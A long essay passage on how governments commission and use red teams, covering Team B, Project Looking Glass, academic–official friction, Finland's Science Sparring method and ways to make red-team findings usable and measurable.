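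Publishing the members' names is easier. A climate scientist who saw the five names in advance could have predicted much of the report, and could have asked Wright to add others. Most other readers would not recognise the names, so the official should also state who chose the members, what views the members had expressed on the question and whether anyone had refused to serve. Publicity may expose members to abuse or professional pressure, which may lead some good candidates to decline. In secret work, the official can give the same information to everyone cleared to read the report.

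A right of reply helps even if the official has chosen the members badly. The climate scientists could reply before EPA decided because American rulemaking includes a public comment period. A classified assessment has no such period, and the analysts who wrote it may not learn about a criticism until a minister has accepted it. The red team should therefore send them its draft, give them enough time to answer, and attach their answer to the report. The agency should have its senior analysts write the reply, which the CIA and its partners failed to do in 1976. The reply also has to be short, because a busy minister is unlikely to read 459 pages but might well read a few pages that refer to a longer document.

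Even an honest exchange of this kind can leave a minister unsure whom to believe. Moynihan thought the objective test of an argument was how well it had predicted and explained events. A commissioning official can prepare for that test by asking both sides for a few dated forecasts before the argument ends. The objectives panel's forecast of 500 bombers was badly wrong but more useful than most of what the panel wrote about Soviet grand strategy, because by 1984 anyone with the production figures could check it.

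## How officials and academics work differently

A red team with well-chosen members can still disappoint both officials and academics if the two groups expect different things from the work. In 1979 the social scientist Nathan Caplan argued that researchers and policymakers formed two communities, much as C. P. Snow had described the sciences and the humanities as two cultures. In his account, policymakers are practical people occupied with obvious and immediate problems, while social scientists care about pure science and esoteric questions. He thought this was the main reason governments made so little use of research, and scholars still use his explanation.

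Newman, Cherney and Head (2016), in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, tested the two-communities account on Australian public servants. They surveyed 2,084 of them, held 126 interviews, and concluded that the account was misleading. More than 60 per cent of those surveyed had used academic research in something they wrote during the previous year, although only 28 per cent said they always or usually adapted it to inform policy. Answers ranged from heavy use to none. Newman and colleagues also objected that writers on the subject usually group civil servants with elected politicians, although their jobs and incentives differ.

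The survey's response rate is unknown because departments, to protect their employees' anonymity, often had managers distribute the questionnaire. The survey also covered only officials, so it can't show how much academics differ from one another. Officials may also vary widely in how much research they read and still all work under rules very different from a university's.

This variation helps anyone setting up a joint red team, because some officials already work well with researchers. *Revisiting The 'Two Communities' Metaphor of Research Utilisation* (Newman, 2014) reports that, in the same survey, officials who used research were more likely to have a postgraduate degree and to have worked in a university. But even an official with a doctorate has to produce advice for a minister, so her job differs from a professor's in several ways.

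### What counts as an answer

Academics usually want to explain how something works in general, whereas officials have to choose between a few options. Suppose a government asks a red team to examine its plan for spending on flood defences. An economist on the team may report that the method undervalues the damage in poorer towns, because houses there are cheaper. She may consider the work finished, and a journal might publish it. The official still doesn't know whether correcting the method would change which towns get a flood wall. She might be able to find out with one more calculation, but she won't do it unless she knows he needs it.

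Officials in the Australian interviews complained about this kind of gap. One official from the Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, said many academics weren't doing the research policymakers needed. Another recalled that her state's housing department used to pay for research and then not use it, because it wasn't useful. She worried that this gave the government a reason to stop paying for research altogether.

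Some officials also admitted that their departments wanted a particular answer. One described "policy-based evidence", in which a department decides what to do and then looks for research that seems to support it. If a whole body of work challenges the decision, he said, "it just gets wiped". A red team in such a department may answer the question well and still be told that its findings are irrelevant.

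Politicians sometimes have a better reason to set research aside. A federal education official told Newman and colleagues that voters elect politicians to deliver certain things, which don't have to be evidence-based. A red team can tell a minister that her plan will not achieve its aim or will cost more than she thinks, but it shouldn't report the aim itself as a mistake just because its members would have chosen a different one.

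### How each side expresses doubt

Academics learn to attach conditions to every result, and a former senior official in the Australian prime minister's department complained that their writing is often obscure to anyone outside their field. Officials tend to express doubt in general terms and then leave it out of the details. David Blagden, the Exeter academic who criticised the British government's ranking of risks, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that security documents routinely begin by saying the world is ever more uncertain, then describe the threats with great confidence. He thought this confidence helped to justify keeping small stocks of fuel and munitions, since planners believed they knew how much they would need.

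A joint report can easily combine both habits, with a vague warning in the foreword and so many qualifications in the chapters that readers can't tell which ones matter. Doubt matters most where it could change the decision. Suppose a red team estimates a 5 to 30 per cent chance that a backup power system will fail, and a failure would cost £50 million. A £2 million repair that removes the risk is worth making if the chance of failure is above 4 per cent (2/50), so the official can approve it without a more precise estimate. If the repair costs £10 million, the threshold is 20 per cent, which falls within the estimated range, and the academics should say prominently that they can't tell whether the repair is worth the money.

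### Late answers and late questions

One person in the Australian interviews complained that academics, asked how to improve the hospital system, would offer their thoughts in two years' time. "Well who gives a damn," the person said. A state treasury official said she struggled to get quick analysis from universities because their timetables didn't match hers. An official in another department found that universities preferred longer projects even in their consultancy work.

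Simon Harwood, who chaired a group of 66 British universities that do research on national security, made the opposite complaint. He said that debate seemed to happen inside government, which told academics about its decisions afterwards. He wanted academics to be able to comment before the government published Green Papers, in which it consults on policies, and White Papers, in which it sets them out.

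Harwood's members would presumably gain from closer ties with government, but his complaint helps to explain the Australian complaint. If a department consults academics only after it has settled a policy, even a quick answer will come too late. A former senior official in Canberra suggested inviting several academics in at the start, while ministers were still undecided, and talking with them regularly instead of signing a contract and waiting for a report. Officials would then have to trust the academics not to leak options that ministers might later reject.

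The difference in timescales can also help a red team. In *Six Benefits of Academics Working with Government*, Dutton and Weisser Harris describe a short, intense project in which their Oxford research centre worked with a UK government team to help other countries improve their cybersecurity. One of the academics had been studying the internet for more than four decades, and the officials could draw on that work. Dutton and Weisser Harris think academics who chase policy questions will always arrive late, but officials can look for someone whose research is already relevant.

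A commissioning official with six weeks should ask outside experts what they already know. New research makes more sense for a question that will recur, such as how to score risks in the next edition of a national assessment.

### Credit and blame

Academics build careers on work published under their own names. Public servants usually write for a department that presents a single position and, as Newman and colleagues point out, protects individuals from being identified. An official in Australia's families department said that universities' emphasis on publishing could cause tension, and that researchers often had little interest in the work her department wanted.

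Universities increasingly want their research to have an effect outside academia, and Dutton and Weisser Harris count this effect among the benefits of working with government. But academics and officials may want to describe the same success differently. A professor gains from saying that her red team made a minister drop a bad plan, whereas the minister would rather announce a good plan without mentioning the bad one. If the professor has to keep quiet, she may have nothing to show a promotion committee. Senior academics can often accept that, but younger ones may decline to take part, and the red team then loses people with more recent training and fewer old ties to the department.

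If a plan fails, officials take most of the blame. An inquiry will question the people who approved it, and a red team's report will be evidence that somebody warned them. Officials therefore have a reason to narrow the team's questions or ask for its comments orally. Blagden told the peers that decision-makers respond to the fear of being wrong by adding risks to the published list or stretching its categories. The 2015 assessment included "instability overseas", which could mean almost anything. Such a list is hard to prove wrong but of little use in deciding what to prepare for.

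Academics on a red team face a milder version of the same temptation. They may list every fault they can think of, because a false alarm does them little harm, while missing a fault that later causes a disaster would be embarrassing. The commissioning official can ask them to rank their objections and say which they would drop first.

### Project Looking Glass

J. Richard Hackman, a Harvard psychologist who studied teams, was working with the US government on collaboration between intelligence agencies before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *The Science of Teamwork in the Intelligence Community*, Ferringer (2024) retells a former student's memory of Hackman telling his class two days after the attacks that he had failed the country because his findings had not come soon enough. This was a harsh judgement, since nobody knows whether the agencies would have used the findings or whether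 the findings would have helped.

After the attacks, Hackman and his colleague Anita Woolley studied Project Looking Glass, an exercise devised by Fred Ambrose, a senior CIA officer. Red teams of scientists and engineers played terrorists, and blue teams of intelligence and law-enforcement staff tried to work out what they were planning. The CIA asked psychologists to watch, at first mainly to learn how technically skilled terrorists think and organise.

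Hackman, in *Collaborative Intelligence*, describes a three-day exercise in which the target was a coastal city with a naval base. The red team, which included a university chemist, spent a day hearing lectures on terrorist ideas and tactics. Its members then reviewed their purpose, listed what each knew and whom they could consult, and started to plan. The blue team, which included military intelligence analysts and an FBI agent, could see video of some of these discussions and intercept some messages. Its members introduced themselves by organisation and role, and then weren't sure what to do. As they grew more worried, they asked for more and more data. Eventually someone from the team playing the other intelligence agencies told them they were behaving like "data junkies".

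The observers soon realised that the blue teams needed more attention than the red ones. One of them, Rob Johnston, recalled that by the end, the exercise "was all about fixing the blue teams". During a week-long exercise, two blue teams made more than 150 requests for information. One kept a spreadsheet of over 20 pages to track its requests but hardly discussed what the answers meant. The blue teams also neglected their own experts. When a computer scientist offered her view of the terrorists' cyber tactics, a teammate told her, "Honey, let us handle this." The blue teams struggled to detect the plots.

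Everyone on a blue team worked for the government, so Caplan's division between researchers and policymakers can't explain what went wrong. Analysts and police officers from different agencies held stereotypes of one another at least as strong as any that officials hold of professors. A commissioning official who adds an academic to a group drawn from three agencies may find that friction between the agencies causes more trouble than the academic does.

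The reason the red teams did so much better is less clear. Ferringer reports that the two sides had similar levels of skill, and that Woolley attributed the difference partly to the task, since an attacker needs only one good plan while a defender has to consider many possible attacks. The red teams also shared a scientific background and had spent a day learning a common outlook. Because the teams differed in all these ways, how much each one mattered can't be determined from the exercise. Still, members of a real red team might remember that their job is easier before concluding that the officials who wrote the plan are incompetent.

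The psychologists made their most useful finding on a question that nobody had asked them to study. A strict sponsor might have told them to keep watching the terrorists. Officials are right to complain when researchers ignore their question, but a contract that forbids work on any other subject could prevent a discovery like this one.

Drawing on his work with the agencies, Hackman listed six conditions that help a team, including a compelling purpose, the right members and clear rules of conduct. He estimated that these conditions account for 60 per cent of the differences in how well teams perform. He attributed another 30 per cent to how well the leader launches the team, and only 10 per cent to coaching once it is at work. The percentages are guesses based on long experience, but they are a reason to settle a joint red team's purpose and rules before its first meeting.

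Woolley advises choosing someone with moderate expertise and good social skills over the world's leading expert if that person has no social skills. This advice is riskier for a red team than for most teams, because someone who gets on with everybody may be slow to object. A leader could instead take the difficult expert's views in writing.

There is little public evidence that the agencies changed how they built their teams because of this research. The National Counterterrorism Center set up mixed "pursuit teams" after a failed attempt to bring down an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, and Hackman mentions them but doesn't claim credit. Hackman sat on the Intelligence Science Board, an advisory group that the director of national intelligence disbanded in 2010. The following year the National Academies recommended that the director apply behavioural and social science to the agencies' methods,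 training and collaboration, which suggests that this was not yet routine. In 2023, about 20 years after the exercise, the agencies' own university held a seminar at which Woolley presented the research and two senior intelligence officials described their experience of leading teams.

### The same friction inside companies

Some of these difficulties might come from government itself, with its ministers, secrets and public inquiries. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 AI testers in China, provides a rough check because most of the testers worked for technology companies or universities and only two were on government projects.

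Company testers described much the same problems that academics have with governments. Their employers usually called them in after developers had built the software, when changes were expensive. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders couldn't repair the flaw because it was in the system's basic design, and furious managers ordered the team to stop.

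Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They also found companies that did just enough to satisfy the regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would aim to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety.

The study relied on testers' own accounts. The testers' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience, and some had recruited others for the study. Their managers might have described the same events as ordinary decisions about cost. The interviews still show that people who have no minister to protect also ask for criticism too late and resent it when they get it.

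University testers in the same study said they reported their findings directly to regulators, something companies generally avoided doing. So academics' preference for disclosure can cause conflict with any organisation that disclosure could harm. Governments differ from other organisations mainly because they have legal powers to keep information secret and leaders who can claim a mandate from voters when they reject advice.

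### Moving people between the two

Governments can lend officials to universities or bring academics in for a year or two, as the UK Ministry of Defence did when it put Rob Johnson in charge of its challenge office. Newman found that people who use research have often worked in universities, which gives some support to such secondments. But people who already liked research may have been more likely to work in a university, so a year there might do much less for an official who had no interest in going.

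Dutton and Weisser Harris observe that people who move between government and academia quickly adapt to the new culture if they stay. A seconded academic therefore becomes better at explaining each side to the other but less of an outsider. She may be more valuable as the knowledge broker who frames the red team's questions than as one of its critics. Ferringer, who was on loan from the FBI to the agencies' university from 2021 to 2023, played a similar role coming from government. Her essay presents the psychologists' results alongside serving officers' stories about working with rival agencies.

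Universities also employ many former officials, including most of the witnesses at Harwood's hearing. These people already know how government works and can tell a red team which proposals a department has the power to adopt. But their knowledge goes out of date, and their contacts in government can lead departments to overlook other experts. An Australian education official said that joint work often starts with a phone call to an expert whom someone in the department knows of. This is quick, but it is likely to favour former colleagues.

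Some obstacles are contractual, so moving people around will not remove them. Harwood said relations had become much closer over the previous two or three years, but thought commercial rules were still the biggest barrier. British procurement law allowed "innovation partnerships", in which a public body and a supplier develop something new together, but he said nobody had used them in defence and security. Officials also withheld information because sharing it might create a conflict of interest. Their concern was reasonable, since a university that helps decide what the government needs may later bid to supply it. A department could address this by barring red team members from bidding for the resulting work, and would lose little by doing so if it was hiring them mainly to criticise.

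### Writing together and publishing

Officials and academics who draft a report together find out early where they have misunderstood each other. Dutton and Weisser Harris thought their two groups' slides were very different. They also found that each side saved the other a lot of reading. The officials trusted the academics' methods and asked for a short briefing on the results, while the academics didn't study the long administrative documents.

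This division of labour suits a friendly project better than a red team. Officials who receive only a ten-minute summary can't tell whether a criticism depends on a doubtful method, and academics who skip the administrative papers may miss the assumption that most needs challenging. Writing together can also weaken the criticism. One of the Chinese researchers said that testers who know how developers trained a model look for faults in the same places as the developers and run into defences already prepared there.

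A reasonable compromise is for both groups to write the question and the description of the plan together, so that nobody can dismiss the report for getting the facts wrong. The red team should then write its criticisms alone. Officials can correct factual errors and attach a reply, but should not edit the argument.

The academics also need to know, before they start, what they may publish and when. The Energy Department's climate group was promised that nobody would edit its report, and METR can object publicly when Anthropic removes something from its findings. A university researcher usually needs less. She might agree never to name the plan if she can publish an article about the method a year later. The article would give her some credit and let other specialists check the reasoning.

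Hackman and Woolley both published work on Project Looking Glass in 2011, so government secrecy doesn't always prevent academic publication. Ferringer's essay carries a notice that the opinions are hers alone, which lets a government employee publish without speaking for her agency. The essay also quotes an observer's note about a blue-team member who seemed withdrawn because nobody was asking for his input. The published version blacks out his area of expertise. Readers can understand what went wrong without that detail, but they would need it if the finding had been about the terrorists' weapons.

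## What makes a finding usable by a policymaker

An official may agree with everything in a red team's report and still be unable to act on it. To change anything, a finding has to address a decision that someone is responsible for, while the draft is still open to change. The red team has to state how likely the problem is and how serious it would be, and the official needs a way to check the evidence for it. The people who must act need permission to read the finding, and one of them has to reply. Findings tend to fail these conditions in roughly this order, and an early failure makes the later conditions irrelevant. For example, few people will check the evidence behind a criticism of a plan that has already become law.

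### An owner and an open draft

If a red team finds that a draft standard for new hospitals assumes summers no hotter than today's, the person writing the standard can change it. No single official can act on the finding that the country is badly prepared for heatwaves, even if it is true.

Officials often don't know at first which decision they want help with. Lammensalo, Väliniemi and Perälä (2026), in *Päätöksenteon stressitestaus*, a Finnish handbook on red-teaming policy, advise organisers to keep asking questions that may sound stupid, because an official's first account of the need is hardly ever precise enough. If the need stays vague, they think an ordinary consultation may be more useful.

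The UK Ministry of Defence wants red teams to correct an analysis before faulty judgements are "cemented in the minds of key decision-makers". Decision-makers can make up their minds before the documents are final. A minister who has promised on television to create a new programme may have little room to change it, even if her officials have barely started drafting it.

How early outside experts need to contribute depends on the decision. In Finland, according to Lammensalo and colleagues, researchers can still influence the evidence behind a bill if they respond with what they know within a month of a ministry's request. People who want to influence the next government's programme usually start at least two years before the election. A red team can also arrive too early, when officials have put so little on paper that the team spends its time attacking ideas they would have dropped anyway.

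### Likelihood, seriousness and evidence

If a report lists 20 assumptions that "may be wrong", the official has to guess which ones matter. For each assumption, the team should say what would happen if it failed, how bad that would be and roughly how likely the failure is. When nobody can estimate the likelihood, the team should say so instead of inventing a number.

The official also needs to know where the team's claims come from. In the Finnish method, organisers ask researchers to say whether a statement is based on peer-reviewed research or on their own judgement. The discussions follow the Chatham House rule, so participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps people speak frankly, but it makes an expert's judgement harder to check because readers don't know whose it was. Readers can still check claims that cite published studies. When the evidence is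 secret, most readers have to trust the people who saw it, as they did with the British peers' verdict on the secret risk assessment.

### Permission to read it and somebody to answer

The person who can fix a problem may work for another ministry, a local council or a private company. The unpublished report on the AI tests in Arlington, for example, failed to reach companies that relied on the framework it criticised.

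Releasing a finding widely can help attackers. *10 Principles of Good Red Teaming (2003)*, a post on the blog Red Teams, quotes the principle "Don't give good ideas to the bad guys." A team that has found a way into a power station should tell the operator well before it tells the public. This is easier if the team writes a restricted version and a public one from the start, since removing secrets from a finished report may take months of argument, paragraph by paragraph.

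If officials don't have to reply to a finding, the red team can't tell whether they rejected it, misunderstood it or never opened the document. The next team may then repeat the same criticism, or drop a good one because it seems to have failed.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that attempts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when the information is salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. *From regional climate models to usable information* explains the terms. Information is salient if it is relevant to people's needs and helps them decide, credible if it meets scientific standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, and legitimate if it comes from a fair and unbiased process that considers the values and interests of the people concerned.

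The test has a fairly broad basis, since *Volcano alert level systems* reports that Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies. But most of those studies concerned science for environmental or development policy. Advisers in those fields usually want to help a policy succeed, while a red team has to tell officials that a policy may fail.

A finding becomes salient when an official is responsible for acting on it and the policy draft it concerns can still be changed. It becomes credible when officials can check the basis for it. Stating how likely and how serious the problem is helps with both. The test of salience, credibility and legitimacy applies less well to whether a finding is released and whether officials reply to it. The test describes the information and how people produced it, and a ministry can lock a report in a safe even if it meets all three criteria.

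The six conditions leave out legitimacy. The climate report that the US energy secretary commissioned had an eager reader who still had a decision to make, but a judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees. Legitimacy matters most when opponents can challenge a decision, and an official who ignores it while the work is private may face problems later.

In a related paper, Cash, Clark and colleagues explored the trade-offs between the three qualities. Red teams face one of these trade-offs when they choose who may attend. Including a patients' group would make a review of hospital policy more legitimate, but officials might be less willing to admit flaws in their draft in front of the group.

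Decision-makers also judge a finding by who delivers it. *Systems thinking and modelling to support transformative change* cites a survey in which members of the Scottish Parliament said their most valuable information came from trusted organisations they were in regular contact with. A team the officials do not know therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if its findings are right. This is one reason to use a knowledge broker, who may know the officials even when the researchers have never met them.

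### Finland's Science Sparring

The Finnish Academy of Science and Letters employs knowledge brokers who run red teams for ministries. Its method, Science Sparring, grew out of a national project on science advice. Kuosmanen (2022) explained in *The use of Scientific Red Teams in Policy-Drafting* that advice in the form of questions and answers had proved too rigid for complex subjects. Officials can ask only about what they already know to be uncertain. At the first session, in January 2020, researchers commented on early plans for assessing the climate effects of nine pieces of legislation.

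*Policy Red Teaming* (Lammensalo, 2026), a presentation by one of the Academy's brokers, sets out the steps, and the handbook adds detail. Officials and brokers first meet to agree on what the officials need to know, by when, and which draft the researchers will criticise. The brokers then look for four to eight researchers from different fields, normally with doctorates, and talk to each of them separately. At this stage the researchers comment on how the officials have framed the question, so they can object before anyone tries to answer it.

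The officials and brokers prepare a single document that takes an hour or two to read, and everyone receives it at least a week before the workshop. Officials are used to long, detailed papers, so the brokers may have to negotiate the length with them.

Officials and researchers meet in one or two workshops of three to six hours. At a 2025 session on industrial competitiveness, for example, four officials and five researchers met from noon until three. They spent the longest part, 75 minutes, on the current situation, the draft's assumptions and the gaps in its evidence. Interest groups normally do not attend. The brokers who lead the discussion usually know little about the subject beforehand. This helps them stay neutral, but they may not notice when an expert avoids a question.

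The brokers then write a summary, and the participants comment lightly on omissions and misunderstandings. This check can confirm that the summary reports the discussion accurately, but not that the researchers were right. The Academy or the ministry publishes the summary unless they have agreed otherwise.

Each researcher gives only about a day and a half, and the handbook allows three to five working days for an official and five to ten for a broker. But the whole process takes 2 to 12 months, which is too slow for many urgent decisions unless the brokers already know whom to call.

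According to Lammensalo, ten of Finland's twelve ministries had used Science Sparring by June 2026. The Finnish Academy of Science and Letters reports that the government's 2025 guide to consultation on new laws recommends Science Sparring. The interior ministry used it in 2026 on the evidence behind Finland's national risk assessment.

The brokers have a good deal of power. Lammensalo and colleagues acknowledge that personal networks and unconscious bias can affect which researchers they find, and that repeatedly inviting the same people would entrench one way of thinking. The Academy tries to vary researchers' fields, employers, ages, sexes and career stages. A ministry could also ask a second broker to suggest names.

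### A plan that changed

In 2024 the Finnish prime minister's office was preparing a plan to monitor and evaluate state spending on research and development. The secretariat of its research and innovation council asked for a red team, and the Academy held two workshops. The researchers received the draft plan, the proposed indicators for judging whether the spending was effective, and questions to prepare, such as what research had found about how long funding takes to have an effect.

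The discussion led to advice to measure collaboration as broadly as possible, within a clear framework for what the funding should achieve. Officials then changed the weight of some indicators and dropped others. Antti Pelkonen, a chief specialist at the prime minister's office, says in the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters' *Science Sparring still benefits policymakers years later* that the office still uses the framework and the lessons from the sessions.

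The people writing the plan made the request, and they could change the plan without asking a minister to abandon anything. Anyone with both versions could also see what the red team had changed. But the new indicators may not be better, and it may take years to find out whether they show more accurately what the money achieves.

### The Atlantic current

The October 2025 session dealt with a much less certain subject, the effects on Finland if the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation partly or completely stopped. This system of ocean currents helps regulate Europe's climate. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which prepares Finland for disruptions, took part, and Operaatio Arktis, a climate strategy group, prepared the background material.

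The group worked through possible effects on food, infrastructure and other systems, including how one effect might cause another. Afterwards the organiser began to doubt the approach. In a blog post also called *Policy Red Teaming* (2026), Lammensalo points out that scientists don't agree on whether the current will collapse, let alone when. She thought the group had been "essentially creating false precision about an inherently unpredictable future".

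Suppose a forecast depends on five steps, including an ocean current stopping, the climate changing in a particular way and harvests failing as a result. If the probability of each step, given the ones before it, could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, the probability of the whole sequence could be anywhere from 3 to 59 per cent (0.5⁵ to 0.9⁵). An official can't plan a budget with a range that wide, even if each step sounds quite likely and a detailed diagram of all five makes the forecast seem well understood.

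Lammensalo later thought it might have been more productive to ask where Finland's preparations assume a stable climate. Officials could look for those assumptions in their own plans, and correcting them would help whether this current collapsed or something else disrupted the climate. Officials would still need to estimate likelihood, because removing every such assumption would be very expensive and they would have to decide which ones to deal with first.

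The session produced one interesting idea, that a collapse would be permanent. Emergency planners often prepare for temporary supply interruptions. But the organisers concluded that Finland needs the courage to start preparing before the need is urgent, and no particular official could work out from that what to do.

Another difference from the research-funding session is that people with knowledge to offer initiated this one. Lammensalo calls it "supply-driven" and says such sessions need more time to define what officials need to know. That may explain some of the trouble, though a ministry could just as easily have asked for a forecast nobody could make.

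### The organiser's own evidence

Nearly all the published evidence about Science Sparring comes from the Academy, which interviewed people who took part between 2023 and 2025. One of them, Joona Lehtomäki of the environment ministry, still consults a research summary on green corridors for wildlife that was written after a session. This is a better sign that the session was useful than praise on the day, because officials seldom reread a document that doesn't help them. But the Academy chose which comments to publish, and the people it interviewed had already been willing to accept criticism.

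The method spreads partly because satisfied officials recommend it to colleagues, so later participants probably expect it to work. Lammensalo writes that the positive feedback "proves that we are on the right track". The feedback does show that officials value the sessions, but they might rate a pleasant session just as highly if it missed the worst flaw in a draft.

According to Lammensalo and colleagues, the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters has evaluated the method's effects once, in a 2026 report by T. Kärkkäinen. The report found that several officials had used information from the sessions directly in their documents, and attributed this to relevant questions, neutral organisers and short summaries. The evaluation isn't independent, because the Academy published it and Kärkkäinen had previously written a handbook with some of the method's developers. The Academy also cites favourable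 mentions by the OECD and the journal *Nature*, but these are outside recommendations and don't measure the method's effects.

An independent evaluator could ask specialists to judge drafts from before and after each session without knowing which is which. She should also interview officials who considered the method and decided against it, including any in the two ministries that had not used it.

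### Leaders who see no need for criticism

The Finnish handbook lists decision-makers' lack of motivation first among the reasons the method fails. Zenko thinks most leaders lack this motivation. His *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, written six months after his book on red teams appeared, reported that government officials, military commanders and business executives saw no benefit in hearing views that challenged their own. They valued dissent in the abstract but believed that they already knew what was going on, or that somebody would warn them of any serious problem in time.

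In Zenko's experience, leaders would let a red team examine how their staff worked but resisted questions about the ideas behind the work. They were also more comfortable studying an enemy or a competitor than looking for weaknesses in their own organisations. Junior staff often told him after his talks that they wanted to red-team their organisations, but they had nothing to report when he followed up.

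These impressions come from talks and conversations, and people with complaints may have been especially keen to speak to him. But most of the organisations presumably invited him because somebody there was interested in red teams, so resistance may be greater elsewhere.

Ten Finnish ministries have volunteered drafts for criticism, so probably not everyone in authority dislikes it. But most of the participants were civil servants who were preparing a policy and invited researchers to question its evidence. A minister who has staked her reputation on the policy has more to lose. The person in charge may therefore not read a red team's report, even if it is sound, addresses an open decision and uses evidence that anyone can check.

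Zenko believed that leaders needed a practical handbook, with a method for making sure someone deals with the problems a red team finds, in order of priority. A handbook helps a leader who already wants to use a red team, but a leader who thinks she knows everything that matters is unlikely to read it.

### A duty to reply

The Finnish method puts no formal pressure on officials to respond. The handbook says only that organisers hope officials will use the findings and tell participants what effect they had. A government could require the person responsible for the decision to reply to each main finding within, say, 30 days. That person would accept the finding, reject it with a reason or pass it to someone with the power to act.

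A duty to reply to a red team's report would make somebody read it. It would not force anyone to follow bad advice, because a reasoned rejection would satisfy the rule. Such a duty might not have made the US aviation regulator act on its red team's warnings in the 1990s, but it would have left a signed record of who had decided to accept the risk. A manager who expects such a record may think harder before signing.

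Similar duties to reply have had mixed results. British ministers replied to the Lords committee's proposal for a permanent office, but promised only to consider it. American agencies must answer significant public comments on proposed rules. In the greenhouse gas case, EPA dropped the contested climate report after such comments but kept its decision. On this evidence, a duty to reply may change officials' stated reasons more than their decisions.

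A strict duty to answer findings could also discourage officials from commissioning red teams, or lead them to ask narrower questions. A team with 60 findings would overwhelm the person who had to answer, who would probably hand the task to a junior colleague. A government could limit the duty to the five most serious findings and require the decision's owner to sign the reply. A more senior official or an auditor could receive a list of any left unanswered. In secret work, the reply could stay secret. With those limits, the duty seems worth trying, since replying takes a few hours and the red team would learn whether anyone understood its criticism.

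### Whether usefulness blunts the criticism

A team that wants officials to use its work may confine itself to changes they can easily make. The changes to the research-funding plan, for example, were useful but rather safe. In Science Sparring, officials choose the draft, agree on the questions and help decide the form of the summary. The handbook says that red teaming does not mean questioning decision-making. This respects elected politicians' right to decide, but a researcher who thinks the entire policy is a mistake might take it as a hint to keep quiet.

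Giving a team complete freedom does not guarantee better criticism, as Team B showed when it spent much of its time attacking old estimates. A session can also be bold and still be useful. In 2025 researchers reviewed the evidence for the Finnish justice ministry's policy on civil society (charities, associations and similar groups). They questioned whether civil society is always good for democracy and whether its partnership with government will continue as it is. They also found that nobody had comprehensive data on the state of Finnish civil society.

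Those criticisms challenged the basis of the policy, and the ministry could still use them because it had not yet started writing its vision for civil society. Six months later, they might have been useless. By the end of the process, a team can usually offer only small corrections, so officials who want a fundamental challenge should ask for it before they have drafted much, when radical criticism can still be practical.

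The commissioning official will always lack the power to act on some objections. The team can put these on a separate page addressed to the person who could act on them, and the official can agree at the start to pass that page on unedited. The team can then help the official and still say that the minister's plan will fail.

### Warnings that leave no trace

Lammensalo and colleagues observe that tracing the influence of knowledge is much harder than seeing where a document formally uses it. A red team's warning is also hard to evaluate when no disaster follows. If officials heeded the warning, the disaster might not have happened even without it, and if they ignored the warning, it may still have been right.

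Suppose red teams identify 50 separate weaknesses, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a failure in any year, and officials repair them all. On average, the repairs prevent one failure a year. Without them, there would still be a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of a year with no failures, so one quiet year is poor evidence that the red teams helped. Three quiet years in a row would be better evidence, because the chance of that without the repairs is only about 5 per cent (0.98¹⁵⁰). However, the minister will probably have changed jobs by then, and few governments keep a list of 50 comparable repairs.

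Governments can measure how well a team finds flaws more easily than how much harm it prevents. An official can plant a few errors in a draft and count how many the team catches, provided she removes any it misses before anyone relies on the draft. However, officials are likely to plant errors they can easily imagine, and outsiders are there partly to find errors that officials would not think of.

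Comparing the findings of two separate teams can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws in a plan and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team caught two-thirds of the second team's flaws, so it may have caught about two-thirds of all the flaws, which implies a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. If the teams have the same blind spots, their lists will overlap more, and an official using the estimate will underestimate how many flaws remain.
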